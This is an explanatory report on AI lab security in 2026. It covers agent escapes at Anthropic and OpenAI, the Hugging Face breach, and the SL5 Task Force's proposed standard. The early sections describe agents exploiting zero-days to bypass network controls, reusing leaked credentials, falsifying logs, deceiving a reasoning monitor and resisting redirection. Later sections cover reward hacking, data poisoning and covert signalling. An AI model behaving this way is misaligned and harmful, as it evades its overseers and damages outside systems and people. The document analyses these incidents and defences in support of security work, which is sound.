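The Associated Press reports that critics argue many of the incidents resulted from security lapses by the companies. Anthropic's four incidents are the clearest support for this argument. The company had relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the environment, and nobody made sure it was correct. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It is known practice to cut a test network off from the internet and check that it is isolated.

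Anthropic's monitoring was also weak. It watched some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. If reviewers had read a random 1% of those runs, they would have had only about a 6% chance of seeing any of the six. The January incident went unnoticed for about seven months. According to a letter published by US Rep. Casar's office, nothing suggests that Anthropic's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic did find three of them within two days of starting to look, so the evidence was already in its records.

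At OpenAI, many research jobs shared one login to the internal software service. One machine had a publicly known flaw that agents could exploit. Secrets left behind by agents that had broken in earlier remained readable to others, and a different model later used them to regain administrator access. Using separate logins, installing updates promptly and cleaning up thoroughly after a break-in are known practice. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) both stress the missed warnings.

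OpenAI had some of the controls that critics say were missing. On 9 July its network controls blocked an agent that tried to reach the internet. The agent then got round them through the software service, where agents had found flaws unknown to its developer (zero-days). RAND expects attackers with a supply of zero-days mainly at SL4, and OpenAI was reportedly no higher than SL3 several months later.

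The number of agents made this harder. If each of 1,200 agents independently had a one in 1,000 chance of getting through a barrier, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 70%, and that agent could share its method with the others on a message board. A second barrier of the same strength would cut the chance to about 0.1%, but only if the same flaw did not open both. OpenAI's report lists defence in depth as one of the main lessons.

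### The case that AI agents are a new kind of insider

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. On this view, the usual defences against insiders do not suit an agent working inside a company's network, because the company cannot run a background check on it or deter it with the threat of prison.

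Companies also look for insiders who depart from their normal behaviour, but attacking systems is normal in a cyber evaluation. This may be why the June alarm did so little good. The on-call staff correctly traced the scanning to an evaluation, which was an innocent explanation for it.

The UK incident is the best evidence for this view. The testers wanted Mythos 5 to have internet access, so the problem was not a failure to isolate it. They needed a way to keep a connected agent within the limits of its task, and agents doing useful work for companies will often need a connection too. The Associated Press reports that Anthropic found it very hard to turn the model away from the attack, even after telling it that it was on the wrong path and dealing with real people. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to block internet access by default. If an evaluation needs access, Anthropic will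 work with the partner to check whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes beyond its task.

Anthropic has also changed its mind about its own incidents. In July it called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude had kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. It later said it should not have relied so heavily on what the model wrote. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 transcript with clearer signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. They concluded that its reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it was reckless about harm. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still far too often for a company to rely on the model's good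 behaviour.

Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's claims that it was in a simulation. A separate monitor that blocks dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

Agents may tamper with the records too. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says none of the attempts it saw affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately use. The two findings may concern different records, but both are reasons to keep a copy of the logs where agents cannot reach it.

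Basic failures are enough to explain how Anthropic's models reached the internet and why OpenAI's agents had weeks to practise before they attacked Hugging Face. Even without such failures, a company would have to decide what to do with an agent that has permission to be online. IANS notes that OpenAI's report leaves open which standards and controls the industry should adopt.

### What the companies changed

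Most of the corrective measures in the companies' reports are known practice or adaptations of it.

| Measure | Company | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Several independent barriers to the internet | OpenAI | Known practice |
| Checking before each evaluation that the sandbox is sealed | Anthropic and its testing partners | Known practice |
| Removing the shared login from research jobs | OpenAI | Known practice |
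| Rules on who responds to an incident and who can stop the work | OpenAI | Known practice |
| Telling the model which systems it may attack | Anthropic and its testing partners | Adaptation |
| Using AI agents to look for ways out of a sandbox | Both | Adaptation |
| Blocking an escape attempt before the action runs | Anthropic | Adaptation, verging on research |
| Reading a model's reasoning for signs of deception or sabotage | Both | Research |
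| Finding and fixing training tasks that reward cheating | Both | Research, mostly by alignment staff |

Human penetration testers already get written limits on what they may attack. Anthropic has adapted this practice for AI agents, advising partners to write the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than statements of fact ("You do not have internet access"). If someone leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and gives the model a reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise. Anthropic also wants partners to confirm that each task has a solution, since agents with impossible tasks are more likely to look outside the test environment.

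OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for. In June, people who received an alarm decided not to stop the evaluation, so the new requirement that staff pause a run unless they can quickly rule out a real problem may matter as much as the monitoring.

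To study why the models behave this way, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several public models, misbehaved less. Anthropic does not claim that cheating is the only cause. It had frozen changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, but some flawed ones still got through. A security team can't fix these training problems alone, but it has to contain the resulting models.

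### Tests of the new containment

On 23 October, OpenAI described its rebuilt research environments in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. Models in training now work offline, behind several layers of isolation. Before restarting, the company had teams of its own agents try to break out.

The agents succeeded. According to OpenAI's statement, quoted by The Tribune, they found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. They escaped from sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated across barriers meant to separate them. OpenAI fixed the problems and said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Such a test is much better evidence than a description of the design, but OpenAI's claim does not rule out routes that take more effort.

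One of the flaws was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's developers had fixed the bug in their code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not released a new version. A company that installed every official update immediately would still have had the flaw.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research reported other weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions out of the monitoring system. OpenAI told them that it had since fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

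## The SL5 Task Force: research on defence against states

The SL5 Task Force researches how to run an AI lab that would probably withstand theft and sabotage by the most capable states. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic claims to have this level of security, and much of their security work in 2026 closed gaps in defences they already had.

### Who takes part

The task force began in March 2025 inside the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. Thiergart led it with Philip Reiner, the think tank's chief executive. Thiergart said it had around 40 people in May, and by the end of the year more than 100 had taken part. The think tank's *2025 Annual Report* credits Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, with supporting the project. Amazon's cloud business, Meta and Microsoft also funded the think tank that year, but the report does not link their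 gifts to the task force.

The project may since have become more independent. Lisa Thiergart's profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, calls Security Level 5 an "AI Security Tech Lab" and lists Thiergart as its founder and chief executive.

Participants join one of two tracks. In the executive track, decision-makers from labs, chip companies, datacenter operators and government advise on strategy and obstacles. In the technical track, security engineers draft the controls and look for faults in them.

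The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* thanks several lab employees, including Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, and three others from Anthropic. It lists only former staff from Google, although the task force says the list is unfinished. According to a note, being listed does not necessarily mean that someone endorses the whole document.

A security chief can therefore help write a requirement that his own company has no plan to meet. This probably makes the engineers more candid, but it also makes their involvement weak evidence that any lab will adopt the result. Some of them may want outside pressure. According to the think tank's annual report, the security chief of one AI lab encouraged the group to keep challenging the status quo.

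### What the first standard covers

Version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026, contains 43 controls, written as an overlay on the NIST catalogue that RAND later used for SL3. It is much shorter than RAND's SL3 list, which has 262 controls, because the task force has so far written only the controls that take years to prepare. The task force plans to build the complete version on Impact Level 6, the US military's requirements for cloud systems that hold secret information.

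The task force designed the controls to defend against an operation comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Besides the model weights, it wants to protect research and software that would help a rival build a similar model, data that a saboteur could poison, and model answers that a rival could use for distillation.

The task force mainly has in mind a lab that is close to automating its own research. It argues that such a lab would increasingly earn its money from what its models discover in-house, and less from selling access to them. This assumption makes an air gap conceivable and avoids the problem RAND found hardest, which is protecting a model that answers customers over the internet. Thiergart said in 2025 that it was still an open question whether a lab could serve a model at all at SL5. A lab that still depended on subscriptions would need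 other, less protected models for its customers.

### An isolated network

The lab's most sensitive work would move to a network with no outside connections. The network could join several sites, including an office in San Francisco, through encrypted links. Each link would pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one would not expose the traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) already uses this "Rule of Two" for classified information.

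Inside the network, the weights stay in "Weight Enclaves", smaller isolated areas that each occupy a single building. Hardware limits how fast data can leave an enclave, even if every other defence fails. The task force acknowledges that this works only if the weights are much larger than the output researchers need.

If a lab has three terabytes of weights and wants stealing them to take at least ten years, the enclave could send out only about 9.5 kilobytes, or roughly 2,400 tokens, per second. If each AI agent writes 50 tokens per second, fewer than 50 agents could work at once. The task force suggests deleting a model's reasoning before its answers leave the enclave. If reasoning made up nine-tenths of the output, nearly 500 agents could then share the same connection. Alternatively, the best model could send out only short plans for experiments, and weaker models outside the enclave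 could carry them out.

Researchers could still write and test code fairly freely in the wider network, but without web access. Anything that touches the weights directly would first need testing and a digital signature, and the standard bans interactive coding inside the enclaves. This would be hardest on people who study how a model works internally, because they often write a few lines of code, look at the result, then write a few more, and every round would have to wait for approval.

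Air gaps and double encryption are known practice in classified work. Designing an enclave around a training cluster requires adapting these practices. Training one model across several sites, as Microsoft does, may need research, because the standard forbids direct network connections between enclaves. The task force suggests that the sites could train separately for a day and then exchange updates on encrypted disks carried by hand between them, though it calls this idea speculative.

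### Shielded buildings

Everyone with network access to protected information would work in a "Red Zone". The task force bases these areas on ICD 705, the US intelligence community's rules for rooms where staff handle its most sensitive secrets. Red Zones would have soundproof walls, shielding against radio signals and no windows unless safety rules require them. People would enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. The standard bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so researchers would leave their phones outside and could not make video calls from their desks.

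Only staff with the highest of five clearance levels could enter without an escort, and two authorised people would have to be present at all times. Most researchers would presumably have a lower level, so the lab would have to either clear many more of them to the highest level or pay cleared colleagues to escort them.

The servers that hold the weights also need shielded racks, which weaken escaping signals by 100 decibels, to a ten-billionth of their power. The task force worries about spies who measure these signals, and about advanced models that might deliberately vary them to send messages.

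The basic method is known practice, but a datacenter is much larger than a secure room and needs far more power and cooling. Every pipe or cable is an opening in the shield. The task force thinks ICD 705 may need updating. In the agenda for its July workshop, NIST (2026) listed a talk by Luis Cosio, one of its engineers, on an AI version called AI705.

The task force says that how much of ICD 705 a lab needs depends on whether it wants to stop only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of ideas. Soundproofing, for example, does much more to protect a training method than to protect a file of weights that is several terabytes in size.

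### Chips and signed code

The task force wants AI accelerators that protect the weights even when an attacker controls the server the accelerators are installed in. Each chip would prove its identity, encrypt everything it sends to other chips, run only signed code, and resist physical tampering.

Much of this adapts confidential computing. The task force considers current products inadequate. Some protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the server's main processor, and the makers of commercial systems exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees.

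A harder problem is an attack that combines several permitted operations. For example, one approved operation might copy part of the weights into working memory, while another sends the contents of working memory out as a result. Neither is harmful alone. The task force describes two possible defences. In Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024, the chip's built-in software checks that operations run in an approved order. Engineers could instead merge operations into larger programs that they have checked beforehand. This approach would not require the chip maker's help, but it could complicate the lab's work. Nobody yet knows whether either method suits everything a lab does with its models.

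The chips themselves would change little about most researchers' work. But a researcher who wrote a faster routine for a training run would have to wait while colleagues checked how it might combine with everything else the chip is allowed to run.

### Clearances for lab staff

The lab would assign every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how much access it gives to protected models and critical systems. All staff would complete a private version of SF-86, the form the US government uses for security clearances. For the top two levels, the lab would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the checks every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest.

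Higher levels carry more obligations. People at the third level would report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. Those at the fourth would also report their travel, and those at the fifth would accept restrictions even after leaving the company. Rules on second jobs might have exposed Linwei Ding's work for Chinese companies, but he could have lied on a form, so the lab would still have to check the answers.

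Governments have long used such clearances. The task force adapts them for private companies, which cannot search government records and must obey employment and privacy laws. It calls its scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearances and says that labs may need the government's help. It is unsure how to vet people who are not US citizens to the same standard, or how far California and Illinois would let a company monitor its staff.

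Thiergart does not think copying the government's process exactly would work either. She considers US clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of the labs' technical staff are not US citizens. She also thinks dividing up information as strictly as government agencies do would reduce productivity too much.

If a lab collected the information required by SF-86, the US security clearance questionnaire, hackers could steal it and use it to blackmail employees. The form covers debts, relationships and foreign contacts. Jeffrey Ladish (2024), in *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, recalls that Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from the US government's personnel agency.

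### Suppliers and outside data

For hardware, the task force mostly refers labs to NIST guidance, which is known practice. A lab would keep an inventory of its suppliers, make them pass its requirements on to their own suppliers, and inspect important parts for counterfeits or tampering, sometimes with X-rays.

The standard also treats data as a supply that someone could tamper with, for example by poisoning training data or planting instructions for AI agents. All outside data would stay in a separate area while software screened it, and anything suspicious would remain there for human review.

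A researcher who found a useful dataset or code library could no longer download it and start work immediately, and the delay might be long. If a lab screened a billion documents and the software wrongly flagged one in 1,000, a person checking 200 a day would need 5,000 working days to review the million harmless documents it flagged. The task force lets labs review only a sample, which saves time but makes the result depend more on the software.

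Reliable screening does not exist yet. The task force calls it an open research problem, says the best available defences are not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and expects labs to invest in research. Of the five parts of the standard, this one depends most clearly on a scientific breakthrough.

### Why it starts with slow measures

The task force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It chose this date partly because it expects a model that can automate AI research to attract attackers more than any earlier model. The standard cites OpenAI, which expects automated researchers by 2028, and a January 2026 statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI might build its own successors within one or two years.

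The task force began with the security measures that a lab could not put in place in an emergency. Chip makers have to include security features before they send a design to the factory, so a lab that states its requirements later has to wait for the next generation. Constructing buildings and assembling a properly vetted staff also take years.

The measures that take longest are also among the most expensive, and in this order labs have to pay for them before they know exactly what the finished standard will require. For example, the task force has not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, so a company that starts construction now may have to guess.

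### A misaligned model as an insider

The task force treats a model that tries to sabotage research or copy itself out of the network as a distinct kind of insider threat. Such a model already works inside the isolated network, so the isolation does not separate it from what it could damage.

Many of the defences against spies would also restrain a model. A limit on outgoing data applies whether a person or a model is trying to move the weights. Code that a model writes would run in a confined environment with few privileges, outside the enclave that holds the weights. OpenAI's agents could not have reached Hugging Face over the internet in July 2026 if they had worked on a network with no outside connection.

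The overlap is much smaller for sabotage. An air gap does not stop a model from falsifying an experiment, and background checks and rules on foreign travel do not apply to it. The first version of the standard has no measures aimed specifically at misaligned models, but the task force says later versions probably will.

Thiergart said in 2025 that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment could gain time by preventing a model from immediately escaping or taking over a datacenter.

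### Open questions and prototypes

The task force highlights three uncertainties that could change the design: whether private vetting is good enough, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious data, and whether encrypted links over long distances can withstand the strongest states. If the links cannot, labs might have to give up training across several sites or do it in a very different way.

Answering some of the task force's other questions will take measurement more than new science. It has not set the limits on outgoing data, which depend on the size of the weights and how long a theft should take. It does not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. It is also unsure how far a company's own approval of its buildings could be trusted. Under the standard, the chief security officer or a site manager certifies the buildings, while a government agency would normally certify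 classified rooms. An employer in a hurry could pressure either of them to approve a building.

Prototypes should help answer the practical questions. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, an advertisement for research fellows, says the task force will build a prototype SL5 datacenter with AI labs "this year". Fellows would physically test its components on site. They might also build an air gap and measure how it affects researchers' productivity.

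The group does not seem to have published any results, so its prototypes are not yet evidence that the design is secure or that researchers can work in it. It is unclear whether the project is connected with Anthropic's mock research environment, which has no public productivity figure either. Until someone publishes one, people arguing over isolation are mostly guessing.

### Would a lab ever accept this?

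Sceptics think that labs will never work under such isolation. A company that cut its researchers off from the internet, searched their bags and delayed their code might lose its best people and then its lead over competitors. The most capable models would then belong to a competitor with weaker security. In May 2026, even Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years.

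Perhaps more likely, a lab would claim to meet SL5 without doing so. Managers who find a requirement too expensive may adopt something weaker and call it equivalent. Self-certification would make this easier.

The task force replies that it wants to adapt government practice, not copy it unchanged. Researchers could experiment quickly outside the enclaves, use AI models within the isolated network and remain in San Francisco. Thiergart said getting engineers to move to remote datacenters would be extremely hard. She wants to make the systems much simpler, since every additional component gives attackers another possible way in.

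The task force also replies that labs need not work this way yet. It wants them to be able to activate SL5 quickly once they decide to. The target time has varied. The standard allows six months, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six, and the institute's *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three.

Keeping the option open is a good answer to the charge that SL5 would slow research today, but it is less convincing for the period when a lab would have to use the option. The task force expects that to happen when models are close to automating research, and a lab would then lose more from each week of delay than it does now. A shielded building also costs the same whether or not anyone switches on the isolation, and staff who have never practised working offline are unlikely to manage it within six months. A lab could make its staff better prepared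 by moving one small team into the isolated network early.

### Why companies might not pay for it

Ladish, who worked on Anthropic's security team until 2022, thinks that companies have enough reason to reach SL3 and perhaps SL4, but not SL5. He guessed that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but stressed that this was not a careful estimate. A company that spent that much would fall behind competitors that did not.

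Companies have some incentive to invest in security. According to Ladish, Anthropic had two part-time security staff in 2022 and a few dozen full team members by February 2024, when the team was about to double again. No law required this growth. But companies have less incentive to defend against states than against ordinary thieves, who threaten their own business, because much of the harm from a state attack would fall on other people.

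Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of model weights, makes the same point in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. Nevo imagines a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an American model for use in a war. The developer's profits would not suffer in peacetime, so it has little financial reason to look for the backdoor. Nevo also cites companies' published plans. Google DeepMind, for example, recommended only level 2 at the time (now 2+) for models that could help cause mass casualties.

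Ladish thinks protecting weights requires no new fundamental science, although he mentions a RAND estimate that the development work could take up to five years. The task force needs a breakthrough in screening data, but this does not necessarily contradict him, because he was talking about theft and the screening is mainly meant to stop sabotage.

### A national sprint

Nevo wants the US government to lead a two-to-three-year programme, with the White House coordinating the agencies. Like the task force, he wants labs to have the option of SL5 without having to use it immediately. He divides the work into software, hardware, people, facilities and shared security operations.

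Some of it is research in the strict sense. DARPA would develop ways to rewrite insecure software automatically and to prove mathematically that programs behave as intended. Together with the National Science Foundation, it would fund chips that resist physical attacks. Other tasks would give companies what the government already has, such as anti-tamper technology it has been reluctant to share. Every quarter, the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would test important AI systems by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins and deception, because commercial testers cannot copy all the methods that states use.

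The largest item is a new kind of datacenter. The government would first study whether it is feasible, then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them from scratch. In an emergency, a pilot site could also house a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale sites would cost tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and companies would help run them, much as at the Department of Energy's national laboratories.

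Nevo says that each step would be useful even without the rest, which makes the plan less risky than its total cost suggests. The pilots seem especially worthwhile, since the task force could use a small site to answer several of its questions before anyone paid for a large one. IFP's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* (2026) similarly recommends that research centres funded by the US government agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility.

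Government ownership does not guarantee security, however. Ladish describes how Chinese hackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, which the US government had strong reasons to protect, partly by breaking into less secure companies that worked on it. A joint AI datacenter would also have many contractors.

### Lessons from other industries

A government can also require companies to protect themselves. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND report that Open Philanthropy helped fund, compared seven US systems for enforcing security standards in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Government agencies or industry groups created these systems because they believed the market would not provide enough protection.

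The researchers found that a system needs a capable organisation in charge, clear requirements, a way to check compliance, and penalties or the threat of losing a benefit. Where one of these was weak, companies complied less often and security had more gaps. They drew four possible models for AI from this comparison. The ratings below are their own judgements about designs that do not exist yet.

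| Model | How it would work | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards enforced by government | A new agency inspects high-risk developers, tests their defences and can suspend their operations | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass security checks before the US government will use their products | Medium | Medium | Medium |
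| Industry certification | A consortium writes standards, and outside auditors check the companies that join | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own measures and can get intelligence, testing and help with vetting | Low | Low | Low |

The first model is the only one that gets a high rating for security and the only one the researchers expect to defend against states. It also has the highest costs. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could damage American competitiveness, hold back innovation and shut out small firms. They would adjust requirements to a company's risk and size, which should protect small developers but would do little for a large lab competing with foreign companies that face no such rules. They do not recommend a single model. They think strict government standards may be justified if decision-makers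 believe AI could cause a catastrophe, and lighter models if they do not.

An SL5 mandate could force labs to build isolated networks or spend money on research, but it could not by itself produce the missing methods. If nobody knows how to build a reliable filter for poisoned data, for example, an inspector cannot check for one the way they can check for two-person control.

### Who should lead

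In December 2026, after the reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3, two former US security officials called for a larger government role. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who had also led intelligence operations at the NSA, told the Financial Times that labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Rosen, the other official, focused more on government help. She said that labs would benefit from the government's specialised expertise and from classified assessments of the threats they face, Free Press Journal reported.

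Neuberger's argument is strongest for SL3, where the methods are largely known. Rosen's applies better to SL5, because a lab cannot design a defence against a secret attack method if the people who know about it are not allowed to tell anyone there.

There is still a good case for leaving companies in the lead. They know how their researchers work and which restrictions would only lead people to look for workarounds. Mitch and colleagues think industry-written rules could better reflect these practical limits and that companies might follow them more willingly. Thiergart advised outside groups to work on what the labs' security leads say they need, because the labs' security teams will have to implement the measures.

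The government also may not be ready to take over. In July 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology ran a crisis exercise with AI company leaders and former senior officials. The company leaders expected the officials to understand powerful AI tools and act decisively with them, while the officials said that the companies were the experts. The exercise suggests that each side overestimated what the other could do, though a simulation is weaker evidence than systematic research.

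Incentives might get companies to improve their security without the government dictating the design. Thiergart suggested that the government could offer cheaper power or exemptions from some building regulations to labs that reach a certain security level. Power and construction permits are what a lab needs most when it builds a datacenter. The government would still need a trustworthy way to check a lab's security level, or it would be rewarding labs for what they claim about themselves.

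Parts of the research clearly fall to labs, chip makers or the government. Only a lab can measure how much work its researchers get done behind an air gap, and it could publish the figure without revealing its methods. Chip makers have to design the accelerators. Only the government can change the law on vetting, approve the use of NSA-certified encryption devices, or attack a prototype with the tools of a real intelligence service. Thiergart proposed such tests in 2025, and they could begin without a new law or a full-scale datacenter.
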